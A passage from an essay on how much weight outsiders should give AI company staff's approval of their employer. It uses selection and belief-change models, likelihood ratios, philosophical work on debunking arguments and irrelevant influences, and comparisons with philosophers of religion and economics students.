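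Equity can also change what people say without changing what they think. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, found that OpenAI's departing staff could lose all the equity they had already earned if they refused to sign its non-criticism agreement or broke it. For most of them, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement may also have affected the beliefs of people who stayed. If former colleagues keep quiet about why they left, the remaining staff hear fewer arguments against the company, and their immersion becomes more one-sided.

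### When evidence changes her mind

The influences described so far would push Ines towards approval whether or not the company deserved it, except where her recruiters and colleagues gave her good arguments. Evidence can push her in either direction. If evidence is changing her opinion, the change should follow events such as a delayed launch or a broken promise, and well-informed outsiders who hear about the same events should change their opinions in the same direction.

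The best-known examples among lab staff are people who became more doubtful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that he first worried about the company's changing culture. Then, in November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, the company soon rehired him, and three board members who focused on safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo said. He had no inside information about these events, so an attentive outsider could have reacted to much of the same evidence.

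Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI since 2021, gave similar reasons for resigning. In a message to colleagues, reproduced in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, Ngo wrote that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to believe that working at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. Ngo had also gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the part of OpenAI's stated mission that involves making advanced AI go well.

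Both of them came to trust OpenAI less while they worked there, so pay and colleagues don't always make employees more trusting. But growing doubt isn't always a response to evidence. Safety researchers at OpenAI had sceptical colleagues as well as approving ones, and could have drifted towards the sceptics' views for social reasons. Resigning is also a hard choice, and dissonance theory predicts that people will think worse of an employer just after resigning. Someone who distrusts Ines's growing approval because it is convenient has reason to be a little suspicious of a leaver's growing disapproval too.

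Looking at a person's reasons is more useful than looking at which way their views moved. The expert who described value drift offers a good test, which is whether the argument that changed someone's mind is one they would have accepted at the start. Ngo has given reasons of this kind for a different change of mind. He now thinks an opponent was closer to being right in an old dispute about ostracising people who work on making AI more capable. He adds that both of them should first have asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between that work and alignment research. Readers can assess this argument without knowing who was paying Ngo at the time.

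Ines could try the same test. Suppose she points to the launch her company delayed over a safety problem. If her earlier self would have agreed that such a delay should count in the company's favour, then at least part of her change of mind was probably a response to evidence. It would be harder to justify the whole rise from 35% to 81% that way, especially if she doesn't remember starting at 35%.

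## What selection does to the weight of staff testimony

If Ines was already convinced as a student, she can't have got her belief from her shares or her colleagues. Even so, her testimony may give a stranger no evidence that it is true, however well she reasons.

### What an entry test explains

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a classroom that admits only children who pass a reading test. The test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. Sober thought natural selection similarly explains why a trait is common in a population, while only inheritance and development explain why an individual animal has it. Witteveen's *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019) defends this view with the example of Rose, who only dates people with blue eyes. Her taste explains why all her partners have blue eyes,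 but not why her partner Thom does, since his eyes were blue before she met him.

Karen Neander objected that evolution isn't much like a classroom, because selection also affects who is born later. Over many generations, it determines which traits can be inherited and which new variations can build on them, so it helps explain how an individual came to have something as complicated as an eye. Philosophers still disagree about Sober's argument. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, rejects it for relying on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation, while Witteveen thinks it survives.

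Neander's objection has some force for AI companies too. A company's early employees write essays that students read before deciding where to work. If the founders had hired people with a different outlook, Ines might have read different essays and reached a different conclusion. Witteveen discusses a similar case, in which an animal develops a trait only if enough of its neighbours have it, and selection keeps the trait common. Witteveen still attributes the animal's trait to its development. By the same reasoning, the essays explain Ines's belief, and earlier hiring only helps explain why those essays were there to read.

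That explains where her belief came from, but not how much an outsider should learn from it.

### A model of who joins

In this model, the company has a true value V, which is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm than good. Each candidate independently estimates V, with a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Candidates join if their estimate is above 0 and decline otherwise. No candidate is biased or changes their mind.

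Share who join = Φ(V)
Mean estimate among staff = V + φ(V) ÷ Φ(V)

Here φ(V) is the height of the standard bell curve at V, and Φ(V) is the area under the curve to the left of V. The table compares a harmful company with a beneficial one.

| | Harmful (V = −0.5) | Beneficial (V = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who join | 31% | 69% |
| Staff who think the company is net positive | 100% | 100% |
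| Mean estimate among staff | +0.64 | +1.01 |
| Mean estimate among people who declined | −1.01 | −0.64 |

All the staff approve of the company in both cases, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, whether one employee vouches for it or a thousand do.

People who declined are no better as witnesses. If the company is beneficial, 31% of candidates still turn it down, and their mean estimate is −0.64 when the truth is +0.5. A reporter who balances an employee against someone who refused a job there will hear one yes and one no whatever the truth is. The errors cancel only if each group counts in proportion to its size:

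0.69 × 1.01 + 0.31 × (−0.64) = 0.50

The share of candidates who join, on the other hand, is very informative. Suppose an outsider picks ten candidates at random and finds that seven joined and three declined. Each joiner multiplies the odds that the company is beneficial by 0.69 ÷ 0.31, or about 2.24, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. The three refusals cancel three of the joiners, and the other four give a likelihood ratio of about 25. But this share is hard to observe for a real company.

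How strongly staff approve is also some evidence about the company. If an employee reports an estimate of x, the likelihood ratio is eˣ ÷ 2.24. An estimate of 2 gives a ratio of 3.3 in the company's favour, while an estimate of 0.1 gives 0.49. Lukewarm approval therefore counts against the company, because people who only narrowly decided to join make up a larger share of the staff when the company is harmful.

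Applying that result mechanically to real people would be wrong, because hesitant approval like Carlsmith's can come from temperament or candour, and people don't all report their confidence on the same scale.

### The same answer heard by two people

The weight of Ines's answer also depends on how the listener came to ask her. An old classmate knew her before she had made up her mind about the company, when the chance that she would end up approving of it was 69% if it was beneficial and 31% if it was harmful. Her approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.24 for the classmate, who should raise the probability that the company is beneficial from 50% to 69%. She gives a stranger in the company's lobby the same answer for the same reasons, but the stranger should stay at 50% because he or she could not have heard a no.

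The classmate can easily lose this advantage. If six people from the same reading group considered the company and five turned it down, a classmate who thinks only of Ines because she has the interesting job makes the same mistake as the stranger.

Ines herself is in a different position. Helen De Cruz, in *Religious Disagreement*, imagines Kabita, a thoughtful Buddhist. Kabita's belief gives her friend Dan some reason to take Buddhism more seriously, but it would be odd for Kabita to cite her own belief as evidence. Similarly, Ines should rely on whatever convinced her, and selection doesn't make those reasons worse. But she shouldn't take comfort from her colleagues' agreement, because she would find that at a harmful company too. She would learn more by asking the classmates who declined why they did.

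### Two curses

Economists know a version of this problem as the winner's curse. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies were earning poor returns on drilling rights won at auction. Each company estimates how much oil a site holds, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winning one is usually too high.

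In the joining model, staff overestimate a beneficial company by 0.51 on average and a harmful one by 1.14. Just as a bidder can guard against the winner's curse by offering less than its estimate, a cautious candidate could join only if their estimate is above 1. Only 7% of candidates would then join the harmful company, but they would overestimate it by 1.94 on average. A workforce with high standards for joining can therefore be more mistaken about its company than one with ordinary standards.

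In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides whether it happens. Founding a company is a fairly good example. Suppose five groups each have the money and skill to start a frontier lab whose true value would be −0.5. Each has a 31% chance of wrongly thinking this is a good idea, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%.

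The curse applies less directly to staff, because no single engineer can create a company by joining it. But a company doesn't need to convince most candidates. If there are 1,000 qualified candidates for 300 jobs, the harmful company in the model can fill every job with people who sincerely approve of it. Its success in hiring talented idealists would then be weak evidence that most talented idealists approve.

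### Staff who would have joined anyway

So far, everyone in the model has chosen based only on their beliefs. But leogao thinks that for most people at OpenAI a job is just a job. Suppose the pay and the interesting work make up for a moderately bad opinion of the company, so that people join if their estimate is above −1.

| | Harmful (V = −0.5) | Beneficial (V = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who join | 69% | 93% |
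| Staff who think the company is net positive | 45% | 74% |

An employee's yes now has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.66, in the company's favor, and a no has a ratio of about 2.1 against it. Staff opinion is informative now because doubters work there too. But the share of people who join is harder to interpret, because a harmful company that pays well attracts the same 69% as a beneficial one that attracts only believers.

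Approval from idealistic employees is weaker evidence about a company than approval from employees who came for the salary, contrary to the common intuition that idealists are the most trustworthy. People who would never work for a company they thought harmful will approve of their employer wherever they work, while people who came for the salary could have stayed even if they disapproved. If Anthropic's interviews favour people who put principle before money, they may protect its staff from being swayed by their shares but also make the staff's approval less informative. Which effect matters more depends on how much pay changes beliefs after people join.

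Selection also can't remove information that nobody had at the time of hiring. Suppose Ines later sees confidential safety tests that give her a new estimate with independent error. Her verdict on the tests alone would again have a ratio of 2.24, as long as employees who reached the opposite verdict hadn't left. An outsider would therefore do better to ask what she has learned since joining than whether she approves.

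Her second look may not be fresh, however. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, review an experiment by Taber and Lodge in which people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly finding fault with them, and came away with more extreme views. The effect was strongest among people who knew a lot about politics and those who already had strong opinions. If Ines reads the safety tests the same way, her verdict will partly reflect the opinion that led her to join.

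### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

Philosophers have a more general account of why agreement among many people can be weak evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* begins with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Beth and Chad agree with each other and disagree with the third, which seems to favour their answer until the student remembers that Chad copied from Beth. Barnett proposes that a second opinion adds nothing to the first if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

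Jennifer Lackey had argued against discounting dependent opinions in this way. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement adds some evidence. Barnett accepts this, and is sympathetic to the reply that Chad is then already partly independent of Beth, since he might have rejected her answer.

Barnett's second example involves no copying. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, while the millions judge it to be male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should be about equally confident in each answer, because anyone could have predicted that the millions would agree.

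Staff testimony in the joining model is even weaker evidence than the testimony of the millions. The first person to judge the chicken's sex by its strut provides some evidence, because the answer could have been female. The first employee's yes provides none, because an outsider could have predicted it before asking. On Barnett's rule, the whole workforce's agreement counts as much as one employee's opinion, so in this model it provides no evidence either.

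Asking whether employees think for themselves wouldn't reveal the selection effect. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish witnesses who share evidence, witnesses who confer and witnesses with similar backgrounds. None of these need be true of the candidates in the model, and their errors are independent. Their agreement becomes predictable only when the outsider chooses to listen to the ones who joined.

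A group selected this way can be a worse judge than each of its members was before the decision. In the model, any candidate starts with a 69% chance of being right about whether the company is beneficial. The staff always conclude unanimously that it is, so if half of such companies are harmful, they are right half the time.

### The case of philosophers of religion

Like lab staff, philosophers of religion know more than most people about a question that is hard to settle, and many had an opinion on it before they chose the job. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed 139 of them and compared the results with three earlier surveys, one by David Bourget and David Chalmers, one by De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, and one by De Cruz alone.

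| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Bourget and Chalmers, 2014 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 60.5% | 15% |
| De Cruz, 2018 | 61.1% | not surveyed |

A larger survey in 2020 found much the same split. According to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, 69.5% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, while about 67% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism.

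De Cruz's survey suggests that most of the theists who study the arguments for God closely were theists already, so their numbers may not show that close study makes the arguments convincing. Asked why they specialised in the subject, 43.9% of respondents mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience. Of the 118 who were clearly theists, atheists or agnostics, 85 were theists, including 11 former atheists or agnostics. The other 33 included 12 former believers. Without those changes of belief, 86 of the 118 would be believers, almost the same number as now.

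The survey's figures can be read as evidence that studying the arguments undermines faith or that it encourages it. Former believers make up 36% of the atheists and agnostics, while former nonbelievers make up only 13% of the theists. But only 14% of the 86 respondents who started as believers lost their belief, while 34% of the 32 who started as nonbelievers gained one. Selection could produce both patterns. The field attracts people from religious backgrounds, so it has many believers who could lose their faith, and some people may take up the subject because they found religion. The survey would miss people who lost their faith and then their interest in the subject. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own pasts, and the students in Wells and Iyengar's study were poor judges of how much their preferences had changed.

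*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts on God. It grants that theists are probably more likely to choose the field, but replies that selection shapes the rest of philosophy too, because religious students often find the subject hostile and give it up. That may well be true, but it only gives a reason to discount the atheist majority among other philosophers as well, and doesn't make the theist majority more informative. Lab staff present the same difficulty, since the people who know most about a company also chose to work there.

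None of this shows that any individual philosopher is wrong. De Cruz considers a Christian philosopher who realises that a religious upbringing drew them into the field. She thinks this alone gives them little reason to doubt their philosophical views, though being surrounded by like-minded colleagues may give them a false sense of consensus. Other irrelevant influences on a belief can be more troubling.

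Draper and Nichols suspect that such influences are strong in this field. They point out that a philosopher who abandons a theory about the nature of time keeps their job, whereas most religious philosophers at religious institutions would lose theirs if they stopped believing in God, and some would put their marriages at risk. Such pressure might sustain a belief it did not create. De Cruz's respondents could have started out as believers and remained believers partly because of what they stood to lose, and the survey results would be the same. Similarly, if Ines was already convinced when she joined the company and has never changed her mind, she might have changed it by now in a job that paid less.

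## What belief change does to the weight of staff testimony

A critic might tell Ines that she believes her company is net positive only because it pays her. Philosophers have written a good deal about whether someone in her position should become less confident. Whether outsiders should discount her opinion is a separate question, and the answer depends on what she would have said if she worked at a worse company.

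### The argument that pay undermines a belief

A debunking argument attacks a belief through its origin and offers no direct evidence that the belief is false. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, set out its usual form. For Ines, it goes like this:

1. Her pay explains her belief that the company is net positive, and would have produced that belief whether or not it was true.
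2. Anyone who learns that they would hold a belief whether or not it was true should abandon it.
3. So Ines should abandon her belief.

The first premise is too strong for most employees. Ines has also watched her company delay a launch over a safety problem, and nobody can say how much of her approval comes from that and how much from her shares. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* offers a version that needs only probabilities. One example is a billionaire who sincerely concludes, from sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft.

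Worsnip's first premise is that a belief's convenience is some evidence of motivated reasoning. If the billionaire had reasoned without bias, it would be quite a coincidence that he arrived at the belief that suits him. For Ines, how much of a coincidence it would be depends on what people without shares think. If most well-informed outsiders also approved of her company, her approval wouldn't need a special explanation.

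The next premise is that evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence of irrationality, because people who want to believe something tend to give too much weight to evidence for it. Worsnip allows for exceptions. Ines might have looked only for good news but weighed what she found correctly, or her bias might have pushed her towards a belief the evidence supported anyway. But she couldn't tell these cases from irrational ones by introspection, because motivated reasoning feels like following the evidence.

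The last premise is that people should become less confident in a belief when they get evidence that it is irrational. Some philosophers deny this and think Ines should consider only the evidence about the company. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives a good reason to side with Worsnip. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though facts about the hypnotist aren't evidence about Maine's capital.

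Worsnip concludes only that Ines should be less confident. The argument doesn't establish how much less, and it gives no reason to think her company does harm.

Critics and staff may both misjudge the strength of the argument. In the last of five experiments, Plunkett and colleagues studied reactions to scientific explanations of why people hold their beliefs. People were more sceptical of explanations that implied a malfunction when these concerned their own beliefs, and less sceptical when they concerned beliefs they opposed. The experiment didn't test explanations based on salary, but people probably judge them similarly.

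### Causes that do no harm

*You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and gives a reason for it. Many causes of a belief give no reason to hold it, but no reason to doubt it either. In another of White's examples, which Worsnip discusses, White would not believe Hume was born in 1711 without having studied philosophy. White's education has nothing to do with when Hume was born, but it isn't a reason to doubt the date.

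Ines's job may have influenced her in the same harmless way. She saw the argument over the delayed launch because she was in the building, while outsiders heard about it later or not at all. If she believes something only because she works there, the reason may just be that working there gave her better information.

White also thinks that when informed people are split over a question, they have the same reason for doubt whether the split is random or follows their backgrounds and interests. On this view, Ines should worry that informed people disagree with her, but it shouldn't matter that the people who agree with her mostly own shares in the company. Worsnip replies that it does matter, because a split that follows people's interests makes it more likely that motives shaped their opinions, perhaps on both sides.

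Worsnip seems right that the pattern of disagreement can be evidence of bias. But staff and outsiders would also disagree if staff knew more, so their disagreement alone doesn't show whether the cause is bias or knowledge.

### Independent reasons to doubt

Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it shaped a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Since this definition covers both White's education and Ines's shares, Vavova adds a test. Under this test, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

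In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then write to say that they used subliminal cues to make half the participants read the data that way, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. It wouldn't help to reply that pet therapy works and you believe it does, so you must have been in the half they didn't influence, because that assumes the belief the letter gives you reason to doubt.

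Ines can't reassure herself that way either, by saying that her company is good and her shares happened to push her towards the truth. She also has an independent reason for suspicion, because she doesn't need any view about her company to know that profit makes people easier to convince. Pay therefore seems to pass Vavova's test, though it gives her a less definite reason than the letter does, because nobody can give her a figure like the letter's 50% chance of a particular distortion.

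Vavova points out that people can't correct for an influence on their beliefs without knowing how it affected them. Ines knows that owning shares pushes her towards approval, so unlike many people who discover such an influence, she at least knows which way to adjust.

Ines might also find independent reassurance. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and those that depend on how the world is, while Harvard students tended to reject it. Cohen thought the two schools were equally good, so Vavova thinks the pattern gave him reason to worry about his own view. He could have worried less if he had known that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic, and so more likely to sway students unduly. Similarly,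 Ines could worry less if she had sold her shares two years ago and still approved, or if the critics she disagrees with depended on donors who expected criticism.

White objects to tests that require people to prove their own reliability on independent grounds, because nobody could pass such a test for all their beliefs at once. Vavova's test avoids this problem because it depends only on whether there is independent reason to think a belief is mistaken. An employee with no shares and a varied group of friends might have no such reason, in which case she wouldn't need to prove her reliability.

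### Misapplying a standard or adopting a new one

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that an irrelevant influence should reduce people's confidence only if it put them at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning. Elga compares such an influence to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair pilots' judgment while leaving them confident and relaxed. A pilot who has calculated that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to risk hypoxia, should become much less sure of the calculation, even if it is perfect.

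Ines would be like the pilot if she thought a broken safety promise counted heavily against any AI company, but kept finding excuses when her own company broke one. White suggests that a person in this position should reassess the arguments. Worsnip answers that motivated reasoning could distort the reassessment too. Similarly, a pilot who rechecked the fuel calculation without descending could make the same mistake again.

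But working at the company might change her standards. Perhaps she arrived trusting long-range forecasts and now gives more weight to what engineers see in practice. Perhaps she also applies this new standard consistently to every company. Elga thinks that learning where a standard came from gives a person no special reason to doubt it. In another of Elga's examples, Jill's parents tossed a coin when she was a baby and gave her a treatment that made arguments for God seem more persuasive. Jill may reasonably end up believing in God while knowing that the coin toss shaped her judgment. If this were never reasonable, Elga argues, no reasonable person could learn that chance had shaped their way of judging.

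Elga grants that somebody's standards must be wrong and that Jill has no independent reason to think hers are right. He considers this no worse than the general sceptical worry that any of us might be coherent but mistaken. Vavova takes the worry more seriously when there is positive evidence of error, and the fact that Ines's standard happens to favour her employer would probably count as such evidence.

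Even if Elga is right about Ines, an outsider may learn nothing from her verdict. Suppose working at any AI company leads people to adopt standards by which that company does well. Each employee could then reason faithfully by their own standards but would approve of a harmful company as readily as a beneficial one.

### A model of people who change their minds

In this model, a company hires people without regard to what they believe about it. When they join, 70% of recruits approve of the company if it is good for the world, and 30% do if it is bad. Afterward, a share c of the doubters come to approve of it whether it is good or bad, and nobody stops approving.

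Staff who approve if the company is good = 0.7 + 0.3c
Staff who approve if the company is bad = 0.3 + 0.7c

| Share of doubters who convert (c) | Approve if good | Approve if bad | Likelihood ratio of approval, in the company's favour | Likelihood ratio of dissent, against the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 65% | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% | 1.04 | 2.33 |
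| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | No dissenters left |

Suppose an outsider starts at 50% and asks a randomly chosen employee, who says yes. The outsider should move to 70% if no doubters convert, but only to 57% if half of them do. Approval becomes worthless as evidence only if every doubter converts, whereas complete self-selection made it worthless immediately in the joining model.

Majority approval can also be evidence that a company is bad. If half the doubters convert and a survey of a large workforce finds that 65% approve, the company is probably bad, since 85% would have approved of a good one. But outsiders don't know c, the share of doubters who convert. A survey result of 85% could come from a good company that converts half its doubters or a bad one that converts 79% of them.

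Evidence-driven change has the opposite effect. Suppose half the doubters at a good company come to approve of it because of the good things they see there, while doubters at a bad company don't change their minds. Then 85% approve of a good company and 30% of a bad one, and the likelihood ratio of approval rises to 2.83. If half the approvers at a bad company also turned against it because of what they saw, the ratio would be 5.67. An outsider would then learn much more from experienced employees than from new recruits.

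Both kinds of change probably happen at real companies, and a fairly small amount of incentive-driven change can outweigh a lot of learning. Suppose half the doubters convert at a good company and a quarter at a bad one. Doubters are then twice as likely to convert at the good company, but the ratio of its approval rate to the bad company's still falls from 2.33 to 1.79. In this model, conversion makes approval more informative only if doubters are more than 5.4 times as likely to convert at a good company as at a bad one. The threshold is so high partly because a bad company starts with more doubters to convert.

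The model assumes that belief change only moves staff towards approving of their company. This fits the effect of owning shares better than the influence of colleagues. Most recruits to a bad company in this model are doubters, so spending time with colleagues there would spread doubt, unlike at a real company where most staff already approve.

### Why dissent keeps more of its weight

The ratio for dissent stays at 2.33 because conversion removes the same share of doubters from a good company as from a bad one. When 90% of doubters convert (c = 0.9), 7% of staff still doubt a bad company and 3% a good one, the same 7 to 3 ratio as before conversion. Offsetting one dissent takes more than three approvals when half the doubters convert, and about 20 when 90% do.

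The same arithmetic applies if doubters keep their opinions but hide them. If half of them say "net positive" because they fear losing equity, approval has a ratio of 1.31, and an outsider can weigh it without knowing whether the doubters changed their minds or are hiding their views.

But the value of dissent as evidence depends on how the outsider comes across it. The ratio of 2.33 applies when the outsider picks an employee at random. A company with 5,000 staff that converted 90% of its doubters would still have 150 dissenters if it were good and 350 if it were bad. At least one of them would probably speak to a journalist in either case, so a single public critic is weak evidence of which kind of company it is. The total number of dissenters would be much stronger evidence if outsiders could count those who stay quiet.

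Suppose another 5% of staff turn against the company over missed promotions or quarrels with a manager, whether or not it does good. At the company that converts 90% of its doubters, dissent would rise to 8% if the company is good and 12% if it is bad, and the ratio would fall from 2.33 to 1.5. When sincere dissent is rare, even a few grudges can make dissent much weaker evidence about the company.

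### Whether an early belief clears an employee

Even if Ines approved of the company before it paid her, other irrelevant influences could have shaped her belief. De Cruz describes how the medieval theologian al-Ghazālī began to question his inherited beliefs after noticing that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims. Ines may have read the essays that convinced her because a friend ran a reading group, and another friend might have chosen different ones. She may also have wanted a career in AI at nineteen, which would already have made it convenient to approve of the companies that could offer her one.

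In the model, early influences work the same way as later ones. Suppose a persuasive student group converts half of all doubters before anyone applies, regardless of whether the company is good. Recruits would then arrive with approval rates of 85% at a good company and 65% at a bad one, and the ratio would be 1.31, the same as if pay had converted them later.

An early date still gives testimony some extra weight, because it rules out one influence that pushes nearly every employee in the same direction. Influences on students are presumably more mixed, and some reading groups would have taught Ines that the labs were reckless.

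It also doesn't show that pay has had no effect since. Suppose 70% of staff approve of a good company and 30% initially approve of a bad one, but half of that 30% would turn against the bad company after seeing how it behaved. Approval there would fall to 15%, making the ratio between the two companies 4.67. If owning shares kept all those people loyal, approval at the bad company would stay at 30%, so pay would have halved the ratio to 2.33 without changing anyone's mind.

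This doesn't require Ines to give up a belief she has held since she was a student. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying and gives a person reason to look into the belief further, but not to abandon it. Hers may well be such a case, and she could start by looking again at the critics she dismissed at the time.

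### Arguments that outsiders can check

Ines might also argue that if her company closed, its customers would move to a rival that tests its models less carefully. An outsider can look up which rivals sell comparable models, what testing they publish and where customers have gone when they switched in the past. The answers don't depend on whether Ines joined because of this argument or first heard it from a colleague after her shares had tripled.

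De Cruz similarly thinks that reasoned debate is the best way to evaluate a religious convert's new belief. Conversion can change how a person weighs evidence, so converts can't assume that their new belief is more likely to be right than the old one. Ines's move from 35% to 81% may also have changed how she weighs evidence, so the higher number doesn't deserve more trust just because it is more recent.

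Some of an employee's premises may rest on facts that outsiders can't check. If she says that confidential safety tests went well, outsiders still have to rely on her testimony. But her report of a specific fact is usually more useful than her verdict on the whole company. Wishful thinking can easily bias her judgment of the company's overall effect on the world, but it is less likely to make her misremember whether a launch slipped by three months. It could still affect which facts she mentions.

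Worsnip warns that motivated people often produce arguments that are very hard to refute. Such an argument may go wrong by giving one consideration slightly too much weight, or by relying on a basic value judgment that nobody can prove wrong. For example, Ines might argue that her company is net positive by weighing medical advances against a small chance of human extinction, and a reader could disagree with her weighting without being able to point to a mistake. So failing to find an error in a convenient argument is only limited evidence that it has none.

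A large, motivated workforce has many chances to find an argument that sounds right. If a careful reader has a 5% chance of being fooled by any one bad argument, and staff try 50 unrelated bad arguments on that reader, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

Chance that at least one fools the reader = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Readers can partly correct for this by seeking out the best opposing arguments, though probably fewer people have a financial reason to look for those.

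## Studies that separated selection from change in other groups

Critics have long accused economics of making its students selfish, because its standard models assume that people act in their own interest. Students might learn to behave like the people in the models, or selfish people might be drawn to the subject. University records can help settle this because they begin before a student's first lecture. Researchers have also followed factory workers through promotions and demotions, and have found that people can seem to change their minds after making a choice when they haven't.

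### Who gave money in Zurich

Students at the University of Zurich who were renewing their registration each semester could tick a box to donate 7 francs (about $4) to a loan fund for needy students, and another to donate 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) analysed 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students between 1998 and 2001. Economics students gave to at least one fund in 61.8% of their decisions, and other students in 68.7%.

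New students had to decide whether to give before they had heard a lecture or met their classmates. Those about to study economics already gave less often than other new students, so economics lectures can't explain the whole gap.

| Stage of study | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lectures | 68% | 73% |
| Basic stage (about two years, including the first decision) | 67% | 71% |
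| Main stage | 56% | 70% |
| Doctorate | 61% | 61% |

Even the first decision about whether to give could have reflected earlier influences. Students from high schools that specialised in economics were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give than otherwise similar students. Frey and Meier couldn't tell whether those schools had changed their pupils or attracted less generous ones, but their results stayed the same when they left these students out.

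The 14-point gap in the main stage could mean that economics made students selfish, but it could also come from the exam they must pass to reach that stage, which many fail. If generous economics students failed more often than ungenerous ones, the gap would widen without anyone changing. Economics doctoral students had studied the most theory, so any effect of studying economics should have been largest among them, yet they gave about as often as doctoral students in other subjects.

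Frey and Meier dealt with the exam problem by comparing each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones, so that someone who was ungenerous all along couldn't create a false trend. The gap no longer widened, and the estimated effect of reaching the main stage in economics was, if anything, a slight increase in giving.

*Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?* (Frey and Meier, 2005) calls the charge that economists produce selfish people "unfounded", but its evidence is a bit less decisive. The comparison can only use the 7,129 students, a quarter of the total, who changed their decision about giving at least once. The result for them is also imprecise, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a 28% fall in the odds of giving to a 76% rise, relative to students in other subjects. For a student otherwise equally likely to give or not, a 28% fall in the odds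 would lower the probability of giving from 50% to 42%. A large fall in giving among these students is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

Most of the selection seems to have come from the business students. After the basic stage, Zurich's economics students chose between business economics and political economics, which involves more theory. Before choosing, 61% of the future business students gave, compared with 73% of the future political economists. In the main stage, 54% and 66% gave, so the gap was still 12 points. Both rates were about 7 points lower than before, which looks like change, but the two sets of figures cover partly different students.

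The economics students may not have been selfish. Frey and Meier ran an anonymous survey, which 18% of students answered, and found that economics students were further to the political right on average and had a lower opinion of the two funds. Among students with similar opinions and finances, those in the early years of an economics degree were more likely than others to say they gave. Economics may simply have attracted people who disliked these funds. Similarly, an AI company that hired people for their optimism about technology might also end up with people who approved of the company.

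### Students who took economics without majoring in it

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington, where students could donate to two campaigning organisations, WashPIRG and ATN, when they registered. WashPIRG works on consumer protection and similar causes. The blog Offsetting Behaviour describes ATN as a lobby group for affordable tuition and better university funding. Bauman explained in Stand-Up Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* that the data covered 8,743 students and included their majors, when they took economics classes and whether they donated each quarter.

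About 10% of economics majors gave to ATN, compared with almost 15% of other arts and sciences majors, according to a newspaper article by Bauman quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function*. Bauman and Rose found that the majors gave less because of selection, with no sign that economics classes changed their giving. But students who took economics classes without majoring in the subject gave less afterwards.

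Perhaps the majors had little room to become more sceptical. A term of microeconomics can't do much to someone who already distrusts campaigning groups, but it might change the mind of a literature student hearing the case for free markets for the first time. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the Zurich result well, because 68% of new economics students there were giving and could easily have stopped.

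The result for non-majors has another possible explanation. A student might sign up for an economics class because they are already becoming more interested in business and less interested in campus politics. Their donations would then fall after the class even if they learned nothing in it. Comparing people with their earlier selves controls for fixed differences between them, but not for changes already under way. The same problem could arise with lab staff, since some people probably apply to an AI company because they have started to view it more favorably.

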